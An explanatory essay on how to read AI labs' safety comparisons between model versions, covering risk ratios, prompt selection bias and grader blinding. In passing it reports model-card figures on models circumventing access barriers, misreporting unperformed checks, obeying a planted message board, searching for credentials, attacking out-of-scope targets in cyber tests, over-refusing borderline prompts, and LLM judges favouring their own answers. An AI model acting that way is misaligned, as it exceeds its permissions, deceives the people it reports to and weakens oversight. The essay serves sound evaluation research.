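Some trials report an odds ratio, which avoids this asymmetry. The odds of failure are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the new version's odds by the old version's. Switching from failures to successes inverts the ratio (here, from 0.054 to 18.6). However, readers easily mistake it for a risk ratio, which misleads them when failures are common. In one OpenAI test, the model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through office work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way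 around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The risk ratio is 0.30, a reduction of 70%. The odds ratio is 0.13, and a reader who took it for a risk ratio would think that Astra had cut the rate by 87%.

### Multiples without rates, and points without rates

A multiple such as "4x" is the inverse of a risk ratio. OpenAI uses two such multiples for honesty tests at maximum effort. Sol's rate of misrepresenting its coding work, for example by reporting checks it hadn't done, exceeded Astra's "by 4x". In a test where the search tool was unavailable, Sol's rate of failing to say so exceeded Astra's "by 10x". These phrases usually mean 4 and 10 times as high, which makes the relative reductions 75% and 90%. For every 100 failures by Sol, Astra avoids 75 in the first test and 90 in the second, a smaller difference than the multiples suggest.

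The card has a chart for each test, but anyone who quotes only the sentence gives a multiple without the underlying rates. "4x" could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%. OpenAI's launch post likewise describes Astra as "three times less likely" than Sol to make inaccurate claims about its own capabilities. A table further down gives rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra on what is apparently the same test, and the post could have included them in the original sentence. The relative reduction is 66% and the absolute reduction is 8 percentage points, or one false claim avoided in every 12 or 13 cases.

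If the new version has no failures, we can't calculate how many times safer it is, because that would mean dividing by zero. The relative reduction is then 100%, however rare the failure was in the old version. In the workplace tests without the confirmation policy, Sol's rate was 8.1% for weakening security and 0.4% for circumventing restrictions, while Astra's was zero for both. Both relative reductions are 100%, but the absolute reductions are 8.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

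Several of Google's model cards have the opposite gap, with changes in points but neither version's rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, each compare a model with the one before it:

| Automated test | Better direction | 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Lower | +1.17 points | −0.4 points |
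| Multilingual safety | Lower | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image-to-text safety | Lower | No change | 0.0 |
| Tone | Higher | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +0.84 | +1.1 |

In the safety rows a lower score is better, presumably because it is the share of answers that break Google's policies, so the +5.4 means the result got worse. For tone, a higher score is better. The card marks lower scores as better for refusals, so unjustified refusals apparently rose in both releases. This row is the easiest to misread, because Google DeepMind describes the test as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which sounds like something to increase.

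Both of these cards mark the changes as percentage points, so the units, at least, are clearer than on the earlier Gemini 3 Flash card, which gave an ambiguous −3.1%.

The 5.4-point increase means about one more flagged answer for every 19 test prompts. Google's summary says that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". That is a fair description if the rate rose from 40% to 45.4%, but if it rose from 1% to 6.4%, failures became more than six times as common. Google DeepMind adds that a manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". This is somewhat reassuring, but the card doesn't give the number of each, which matters because a minor policy violation is still a failure and a false positive isn't.

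Readers can't safely add up the changes from one card to the next either, because Google keeps revising its automated tests and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable. Text safety got 1.17 points worse and then 0.4 points better, which suggests but doesn't establish that Gemini 3.8 Flash is still slightly worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash. Testing all three models together and publishing their rates would show whether it is.

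### Does a relative reduction carry over to ordinary use?

A good argument for relative measures is that safety tests are usually much harder than ordinary use. OpenAI built its main content-safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Every run in the barrier test contained a barrier, but most tasks don't, so users can't expect to see Astra's 45-point reduction. They might still see the 70% relative reduction.

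Doctors face the same problem when a trial recruits only high-risk patients. They often apply the trial's relative reduction to their own patient's lower risk, which assumes that the relative reduction is the same at both levels of risk. *An empirical study of the effect of the control rate as a predictor of treatment efficacy in meta-analysis* (Schmid, Lau and colleagues, 1998) tested this assumption in 115 meta-analyses, each of which combined several trials of a treatment. The absolute reduction varied significantly with the comparison group's risk in 31% of them, and the risk ratio did so in only 13%. Relative effects were therefore more consistent across levels of risk, but not always constant.

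Nobody can assume that the same holds for AI models, since training may fix one kind of failure and leave another untouched. Suppose prompts come in several types, with a separate risk ratio RR_i for each. The overall risk ratio in use is then

RR = Σ s_i × RR_i,

where s_i is the share of the old version's failures in use that comes from type i. If every type has the same risk ratio, the mix of prompts makes no difference. Otherwise, it can make an enormous one. Suppose the invented lab's next version is much better at resisting jailbreaks but no better on ordinary prompts:

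| | Old version fails | New version fails | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Test set, half jailbreaks | 20.1% | 5.1% | 75% |
| Actual use, 1 jailbreak per 1,000 prompts | 0.240% | 0.210% | 12.5% |

The lab could truthfully announce a 75% reduction in failures on its test set, while its users would see a 12.5% reduction. Most of the old version's failures in use came from ordinary prompts, because there are so many of them.

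Astra's results give some reason to suspect a gap like this, although a less dramatic one:

| What the grader or monitor counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild flags in the deployment simulation | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |
| Severe flags in the deployment simulation | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |
| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tests, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
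| Engaging with a planted message board | 84% | 27% | 68% |
| Trying to get around a barrier | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Following the message board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% | 100% |

The two smallest reductions come from recorded real work, and the other four come from tests that OpenAI built to create opportunities for misbehaviour. Part of the difference must come from the endpoints, since a mild flag for overconfidence has little in common with obeying a stranger's message. Even so, it would be rash to expect the 70% or 100% reduction from one of the harder tests in daily use. Within the simulation, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent with Astra, even though total flags fell.

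To show that a relative reduction on hard prompts carries over to ordinary ones, a lab would have to count the same endpoint on both. OpenAI could do this for deception. Deception fell by about 75% on its coding test, which uses tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, and OpenAI says that deception flags also fell in the simulation. If OpenAI applied the coding test's definition of a false report to the simulated tasks and again found a reduction near 75%, the "4x" figure would be a reasonable guide to ordinary coding work.

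## How were the test prompts chosen?

Hard prompts raise both versions' failure rates. Depending on how a lab collected them, they can also make a new version look safer than the old one when it isn't.

Eligibility criteria determine who may take part in a clinical trial, such as adults under 75 with high blood pressure and healthy kidneys. Authors report them under CONSORT because a result in those patients may not hold for others. Narrow criteria don't normally favour one arm, since researchers apply them to everyone before treatment starts. A lab loses this protection if it picks prompts by looking at how the old version answered them. A comparable medical trial would admit only patients for whom the old drug had already failed, leaving out everyone who does well on it, and then compare the new drug with the old one.

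### Keeping the prompts that the old version failed

Suppose the invented lab has 1,000 prompts and two versions that are equally safe. Each version fails on 100 prompts, and they share 40 of these failures:

| | New version fails | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Old version passes | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Both versions fail 10% of the 1,000 prompts. Suppose the lab then keeps only the 100 that the old version failed, perhaps because the other 900 seem too easy to rerun. The new version fails 40 of these, so the lab announces a 60% reduction in failures. But the 900 discarded prompts include 60 that only the new version failed.

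If the lab had kept the new version's failures instead, the old version would have looked 60% safer. The apparent reduction is

1 − (shared failures / old version's failures),

and the new version's total number of failures doesn't appear in it. The new version could fail on 300 of the 1,000 prompts, three times as many as the old one, and the lab would still find a 60% reduction as long as only 40 of them were also the old version's failures.

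### What a fresh run removes

Some of the 60% may be luck, because the old version might have passed some of the 100 prompts if it had been run again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People tend to enter blood-pressure trials after an unusually high reading, and their next reading is usually lower even if the treatment does nothing. In a randomised trial this drop happens in both arms and cancels out, but it doesn't if a lab compares the old version's original failures with the new version's fresh answers.

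In an extreme case, keeping only the prompts that the old version failed can make an unchanged model appear to fail half as often. Suppose the old version fails half the time on each of 200 prompts and never on the rest. One run produces about 100 failures. The lab keeps those prompts and runs the same model on them again under a new name, and this time it fails on about 50. If the lab also gives the old version a fresh run on those prompts, that version fails on about 50 too, and the false improvement disappears.

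A fresh run doesn't help if the two versions have different lasting weaknesses. If each version always fails on its own 100 prompts, every rerun will still find 100 failures against 40. Real models presumably have a mixture of lasting weaknesses and chance failures. Suppose that on a rerun the old version fails on 70 of its 100 prompts and the new version fails on 40. The apparent improvement shrinks from 60% to 43%, but it is still false, because the versions are equally safe on the full set.

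In symbols, let p_i be the old version's chance of failing on prompt i, and q_i the new version's. On prompts that the old version failed once, the expected failure rates in fresh runs are

old version: Σ p_i² / Σ p_i

new version: Σ p_i q_i / Σ p_i.

The two rates are equal if each prompt is equally likely to make either version fail. If the new version has the same set of failure probabilities, but attached to different prompts, its rate is always lower.

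### Measurements of the bias

Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this on an earlier generation of language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four sets of language questions and used an algorithm to remove those that a chosen model answered easily. They did this with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. Scores fell throughout. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models did worst on questions filtered against themselves, where almost all dropped several places in the ranking and none rose. The scored copies were trained separately from the copies used as filters, so one unlucky training run can't explain the result.

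The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of elementary tasks. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is loose, since a prompt would pass about a third of the time even if each model erred on only 2% of tries. They then wrote variants of each prompt and discarded the groups that people found hard. They audited the remaining 251 groups and dropped 115, for reasons such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers and grading problems. A lab that collects its old version's safety failures will likewise pick up prompts where the policy is unclear or the grader made a mistake.

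Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied tests whose makers run candidate questions past a panel of models and drop those that too many models get right. Using archived results, Li calculated how many points a model loses by sitting on the panel instead of letting another model take its seat:

| Test | Small panel | Large panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 4.07 points with 8 models | 0.39 points with 96 models |
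| MMLU (general knowledge) | 6.48 points with 8 models | 1.03 points with 64 models |

Li also proved that a model's own vote on which questions to keep can never raise its score if the same answers are used to select the questions and to score the models. In that case, if a lab filters against its old version alone, the old version's score is zero by construction.

The penalty can remain when models are run again. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and its makers used a panel of eight models to choose the questions. Li found separate MMLU runs for five of the eight. Those five did 1.68 points worse on the questions that were kept than similar models not used in the filtering. The penalty ranged from 5.36 points for one model to −1.06 for another, which did better than expected.

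Related models also score slightly lower. When models from one family made up half of a panel, other models in that family lost 0.66 points, even though they hadn't voted. A new version usually belongs to the same family as the old one, so it probably shares some of the old version's disadvantage. That would reduce the bias in a version comparison but not eliminate it.

Using models to build a test doesn't always penalise them. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to write tests of code security and found no systematic bias for or against the models that wrote them. All these studies concern ability or secure coding, so the bias in a lab's tests of harmful answers could be larger or smaller.

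### OpenAI's tests built on earlier failures

At least three of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card start from earlier models' failures:

| Test | Where the prompts come from | OpenAI's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Difficult conversations from actual use, built around cases that existing models handled badly | Error rates don't represent average traffic |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | Attacker models with instructions to jailbreak past GPT models | Earlier models' lower scores are "expected" |
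| Factual errors | Conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake | Error rates should be much higher than in normal use |

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its models had come close to perfect scores on the older tests, which is a good reason to use harder prompts. Most of its warnings are about how high the failure rates are, so readers could easily conclude that comparisons between versions are still sound. OpenAI encourages this conclusion by saying that the scores for earlier models are "intended to shed light on relative performance". But in its jailbreak warning, OpenAI attributes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to prompts "designed to jailbreak earlier models", which implies that part of Astra's lead comes from the choice of prompts.

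How much the choice of prompts affected the results depends on which models' failures the prompts came from. If those models were all older than Sol, then Sol influenced the selection no more than Astra did, and a comparison of the two could be fair. OpenAI refers only to "existing", "past" and "prior" models, so readers can't tell whether Sol was one of them. This matters especially for the test of factual errors, where one of the two measures is whether a model repeats the exact mistake that the user flagged. Sol would be at a disadvantage if it had made those mistakes itself.

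A lab can also select for failures without discarding any prompts, by adjusting a test until a model misbehaves. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" its message-board test to bring out unwanted behaviour. If its staff revised the test while observing Sol's responses, Sol's high failure rate on it is partly a result of those revisions.

OpenAI took half of the fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, but this only partly fixes the problem. A gap between Astra's results on the two halves would suggest that Astra had learned to resist particular attackers rather than jailbreaks in general. But if the unfamiliar attacker also targeted past models, Sol is still at a disadvantage.

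OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests do better on both counts. Their attackers had no role in training and were "quite different" from the ones that did. The attackers also adapt to each model version's replies.

### The October 2025 claim

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The post covers three topics, with three kinds of evidence for each:

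| Topic | Undesired responses in real use (estimate) | Undesired responses as rated by clinicians | Compliant responses to hard prompts | Drop in hard-prompt failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% | About 90% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% | About 60% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% | About 95% |

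The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns show comparisons with an earlier version of GPT-5, from 15 August. The clinicians' figures therefore can't confirm those in the other columns, and the clinicians also often disagreed with one another.

To its credit, OpenAI took its headline range from the estimates of real use. It could have claimed reductions of up to 95% by using the hard prompts, which it "adversarially selected" to provoke bad responses. On two of the three topics, the improvement was clearly larger on the hard prompts than in real use, as we would expect if the selection favoured the new model.

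The real-use estimates also have weaknesses. OpenAI gives them only in relative terms, without either version's failure rate. Relevant conversations are hard to find because only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Any system that detects most of these messages will also flag some harmless ones. The self-harm estimate includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so it doesn't compare the two models alone.

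OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on hard prompts in 13 categories. The mental health and emotional reliance sets were new. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and tested the August version on them retrospectively. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on these two sets. On the 11 older sets, the change in failures ranged from a 58% drop to a 12% rise.

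Selection would produce this pattern if the August version's failures shaped the new sets, but a real improvement could too, because the update targeted these two topics. Self-harm offers a rough check because the update also targeted it, but its prompt sets were older. Failures fell by 47% on one self-harm set and 44% on the other. These relative reductions are substantial, but only about half as large as those on the new sets. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI had already worked on self-harm and had fewer easy gains left.

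Training may also have given the new model an advantage. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to good and bad responses both to teach the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to meet the criteria in such a guide without seeing any of the test prompts.

### A test with only prime numbers

A prompt set can mislead even if nobody chose the prompts because a model had failed on them. In a well-known dispute from 2023, the prompt set was misleading because every question had the same right answer.

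In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which looked like a collapse, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was working out the answer, and both would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. One of the original questions was about 17,077. Only about one in ten numbers of that size is prime, so on a random sample of them the June version would score about 90% and the March version about 10%. Narayanan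 and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. A revised version of the study, responding to the critique, appeared in August 2023.

The study also compared safety using 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. This test was one-sided too, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. To distinguish a safer model from a more reluctant one, a lab has to include harmless requests. OpenAI does this in the Astra card and reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

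Chen and colleagues repeated the sensitive questions inside a jailbreak called AIM, and GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% in the old version to 31% in the new one. They chose AIM because it had the most votes on a website that collects jailbreaks. People presumably voted for it because it worked on the versions of ChatGPT they were using, so the old version's failures may have influenced even this choice.

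### Saying what is out of bounds

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project. The results, which OpenAI published in the Astra card, depended on the instructions:

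| Instructions | Runs with out-of-scope attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether the internet was in scope | 60 of 499 | 12.0% |
| Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

That is a 97% reduction with the same model, which is larger than most of the improvements over Sol that OpenAI reports. If a lab clarified its instructions between two releases and reused the old version's earlier score, it could announce a large safety gain without having changed the model.

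The less explicit wording is also a fair test, since real instructions are often incomplete. UK AISI's own instructions were incomplete in an August 2026 incident, in which it found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its cyber tests in 10 of 122 runs, this time on the real internet. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes its acknowledgement that "the agents were not explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing". The best approach is to test both versions with both wordings and report the results separately. A single average depends on how many prompts of each kind the lab wrote, and it could hide a version that respects limits only when the prompt states them.

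### Choosing prompts without looking at the answers

Taking a random sample of real use avoids choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes close to such a sample, because the company didn't choose its tasks by how badly an earlier model had done. But dangerous situations are rare. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a lab would need a random sample of about 10 million messages to get 1,000 of them.

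The lab can avoid this by selecting conversations based on what the user wrote, regardless of how the model answered. It could randomly sample conversations about psychosis, including those that the old version handled well. Eligibility criteria in a clinical trial work the same way. A heart study recruits people with heart disease without first checking which of them will do badly on the comparator.

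If the lab wants only difficult prompts, it can have people or models choose them without using either version's answers. Li points to a method that uses models from half of the developers to choose the questions and scores only models from the other half. No model is then scored on questions it helped choose, though it may still be related to a model that helped choose them.

Another option is to keep every prompt that either version failed. In the worked example, each version fails on 100 of the 160 prompts kept, or 62.5%, and the false improvement is gone. This works because the lab discards only prompts that both versions passed, so it loses no failures. The relative reduction stays the same as on the full set, but the absolute reduction grows. When the invented lab's failures fell from 40 to 20 in 1,000, at least one version failed on 45 prompts. On those 45, the failure rates are 89%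 and 44%, so the relative reduction is still 50%, but the absolute reduction is 44 percentage points instead of 2. The lab therefore has to run both versions on the full set first and report how many prompts it contained.

None of this prevents training on the test prompts, so the lab also needs prompts that it keeps out of training. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. For a version comparison, the lab must also keep the private prompts from the people who train the new version.

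Leaks of test questions are much harder to fix than to prevent. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) examines the common approach of detecting leaked questions and removing them. In an experiment with a model deliberately trained on test questions, the detector missed enough of them to leave the score substantially inflated. Removing questions also changes the sample, so the remaining questions may not represent the original test.

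A lab should publish its selection rule, whatever method it uses. Li recommends naming the models used for filtering and their families, stating the exact threshold, and keeping the results for every question. The report should also state whether the answers used to select questions also count towards the score.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, shows that such openness is feasible. It keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. Its developers state this rule and check whether it gave those families an advantage. The concern here is the opposite one, that the filter favours the models used to choose the questions, because it keeps questions they handled well. If the invented lab kept only the 900 prompts that its old version passed, the old version would have no failures and the equally safe new version would have 60.

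### Uses for hard prompts

Labs still need prompts that their models fail, if only to know what to fix. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they don't work on Astra. This supports the claim that OpenAI has dealt with those particular attacks. That claim is worth making, but it is narrower than "Astra is safer".

Hard prompts can also give a fair comparison between later models that weren't used to choose them. Of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' main ranking, 16 came out after prompt collection ended. Their test also separates models that would look almost identical on easier questions. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts, but by 29.4 points when a model has to answer each of four related prompts correctly four times.

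Finally, a poor result on a hard set of prompts can be more convincing than a good one. If a lab chose the prompts because the old version failed on them, the selection favours the new version, so a new version that still does no better has probably not improved. In October 2025, ChatGPT's share of acceptable responses on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. The change is small and could be due to chance. But if the August version's failures helped shape that set, the prompts favoured the October version, which still scored no better.

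## Who grades the answers, and do they know which model wrote them?

Even a fair set of prompts gives a misleading comparison if the grader treats the two versions' answers differently. Clinical trials blind their assessors to avoid the same problem. A surgeon who hopes a new dressing works may, without meaning to mislead, record a nearly closed wound as healed but record the same wound as unhealed on a patient who had the old dressing.

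### Does blinding change trial results?

The evidence on how much blinding assessors matters is mixed. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, mostly in the same patients. The outcomes were usually subjective, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatments' benefit by 36% on average when measured by odds ratios. The exaggeration was 22% when measured by risk ratios.

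The total numbers of failures show how this happened:

| | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Comparator | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

The unblinded assessors were lenient with everyone, but about twice as lenient with patients on the new treatment. Assuming the two arms were the same size, the new treatments reduced failures by 5% according to the blinded assessors and by 25% according to the unblinded ones. This is a rough illustration, since the totals mix 21 different trials. A few errors were enough to cause the bias, since reclassifying about 3% of patients in the median trial would have removed it. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so fairly high agreement doesn't rule out bias.

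The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. It did not find that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no exaggeration. There was also no clear pattern of more bias for more subjective outcomes.

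The 2012 study has the cleaner design because its blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same patients, so differences between patients can hardly explain why they disagreed. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. MetaBLIND covers many more trials, but those with blinded assessors may differ from the rest in other ways that hide the bias. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect, but they still recommend blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of study, finds low-certainty evidence of exaggeration from comparisons between trials and moderate-certainty evidence from comparisons within them.

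AI labs have less reason to wait for this dispute to end, because blinding is so easy for them. A lab can delete a model's name from a file, whereas a surgeon can't ignore a scar that reveals which operation a patient had. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove the bias that unblinded people introduce into a trial, but a lab that has kept the answers can give them to new graders who don't know which model wrote them.

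### Human graders

A lab's own staff may know which version is about to launch and may have worked on it. Outside experts have less at stake, but they can still form expectations. For the October 2025 comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention whether they knew which model had written each one. Some clinicians on the project rated responses, and some wrote ideal responses. Anyone who did both would have been judging the new model against a standard they had helped to set.

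The clinicians agreed on whether a response was undesirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair". These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each clinician rated half of the responses undesirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rated only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The post doesn't report the share rated undesirable, so readers can't tell whether the clinicians agreed moderately well or barely more often than chance.

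### LLM judges favour their own answers

An LLM judge has no job or reputation that depends on the launch, and a lab can blind it by leaving the version's name out of its instructions. However, several recent experiments suggest that LLM judges favour answers from their own model or related models even when they aren't told which model wrote them.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. A model might rank its own answer first because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the other seven judges' rankings of the same answer. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight showed the bias, from 0.32 positions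 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria barely changed the bias. The physicians' review isn't finished, so the study can't yet show which judge is closest to expert opinion.

A model used as a judge may favor its own answers even when it only has to decide whether an answer breaks a rule. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a given test. They counted how often each judge wrongly passed an answer that had failed. On the programming tests, six of the twelve judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so this ratio compares small error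 rates. On the tests of simple instructions, most judges also favored their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against more subjective criteria written by doctors, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on the instruction tests but didn't remove it.

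A lab can't avoid the problem by choosing a different model of its own as the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open models and never let a judge grade its own output. Judges still gave answers from other models in their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Familiar wording seems to explain much of this gap. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each word or word fragment in an answer from their own family as to one in an answer from another family, and controlling for this predictability shrank the gap by 61%.

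*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides counter-evidence from a test that removed writing style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200, then graded their own and one another's choices. Most gave their own choices higher marks, but this preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose marks mostly fell on two neighbouring scores. This result could be consistent with the other experiments if judges respond to familiar prose, which the story ingredients didn't contain.

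Some judges underrate their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions.

In a version comparison, the judge may be related to both versions, and the bias will depend on which one it resembles more. If GPT-5.6 Sol graded itself against GPT-6 Astra, it would probably favour its own answers and make Astra's improvement look smaller. If Astra were the judge, the improvement would probably look larger. The direction of the bias is harder to guess with GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older relative of both that OpenAI used as a grader in some of its alignment tests. None of these experiments was designed to measure how a judge treats successive versions of one model, so the size of the bias is uncertain. A lab could check by having the old version, the new version and an outside model grade the same answers. A reduction in failures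 that still appears when the old version is the judge would be fairly convincing.

### Does the name matter?

Showing judges the models' names had different effects in different experiments. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their questions with every answer labelled, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. In *UDA*, real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in smaller ones.

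Chae and colleagues showed judges the same choices labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The label alone changed scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, and all ten judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own. The true source of the choice had almost no effect.

None of these experiments used the labels "old version" and "new version". A grader might expect a new version to be safer, as a surgeon might expect a new dressing to work better. Graders don't need to know which version wrote an answer to decide whether it breaks a policy, so a lab loses nothing by withholding that information.

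### A blinding procedure for version comparisons

A lab could blind its graders in five steps:

1. **Strip names and metadata.** This includes dates, file paths, system prompts and any sentence in which the model identifies itself. The instructions also shouldn't reveal that the lab is testing an improvement.
2. **Shuffle the versions.** Both sets of answers go to the same grader in one randomly ordered batch, so that a stricter mood or an updated judge doesn't affect only one of them. If the grader sees two answers side by side, it should see each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues found that their judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. They counted such pairs as ties, which stops order from favouring either model but also discards some real preferences.
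3. **Normalise the format where this can't change the meaning.** A simple script can remove bold type, headings and bullet points. Asking another model to rewrite the answers is riskier, because it might soften a dangerous instruction or drop a warning.
4. **Test whether graders can guess the version.** With two versions, guessing at random gives 50%. Chae and colleagues' results suggest that hiding a model's identity is difficult. Even without any prose to go on, a simple classifier identified which of ten models had chosen a set of story ingredients 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.
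5. **Publish the details of the grader.** Readers need its exact version and instructions, and its agreement with people on each version's answers.

The third step, adjusting for answer length, can change which version wins. Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 positions better. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 points on the unadjusted scores (58.4 to 55.6), but its answers are about 30% longer. After the adjustment, Sol leads by 0.5 points (57.0 to 56.5). The adjustment hardly affects the comparison between Sol and Astra on HealthBench Professional, where their answers are almost equally long.

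A high score in the fourth step doesn't prove that the grades are biased. New versions tend to be safer, so a grader may correctly guess that the safer of two answers came from the new version. A high score would still be a reason for the lab to look further, for example by regrading some answers with false labels, as Chae and colleagues did. OpenAI already has a similar test, in which Sol had to pick which of two recorded tasks was real. The lab could just as easily ask a judge which of two answers came from the new version.

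A judge's rate of agreement with people is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study matched the human verdict 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42.1% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 66.5% of the comparisons (a kappa of 0.48), and the researchers scored the judges only on the comparisons where the two people agreed.

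### When the grader's errors differ between versions

Graders make two kinds of error: they miss real failures, and they flag acceptable answers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If f is the true failure rate, the observed rate p is

p = Se × f + (1 − Sp) × (1 − f).

The first part is real failures that the grader catches, and the second is false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

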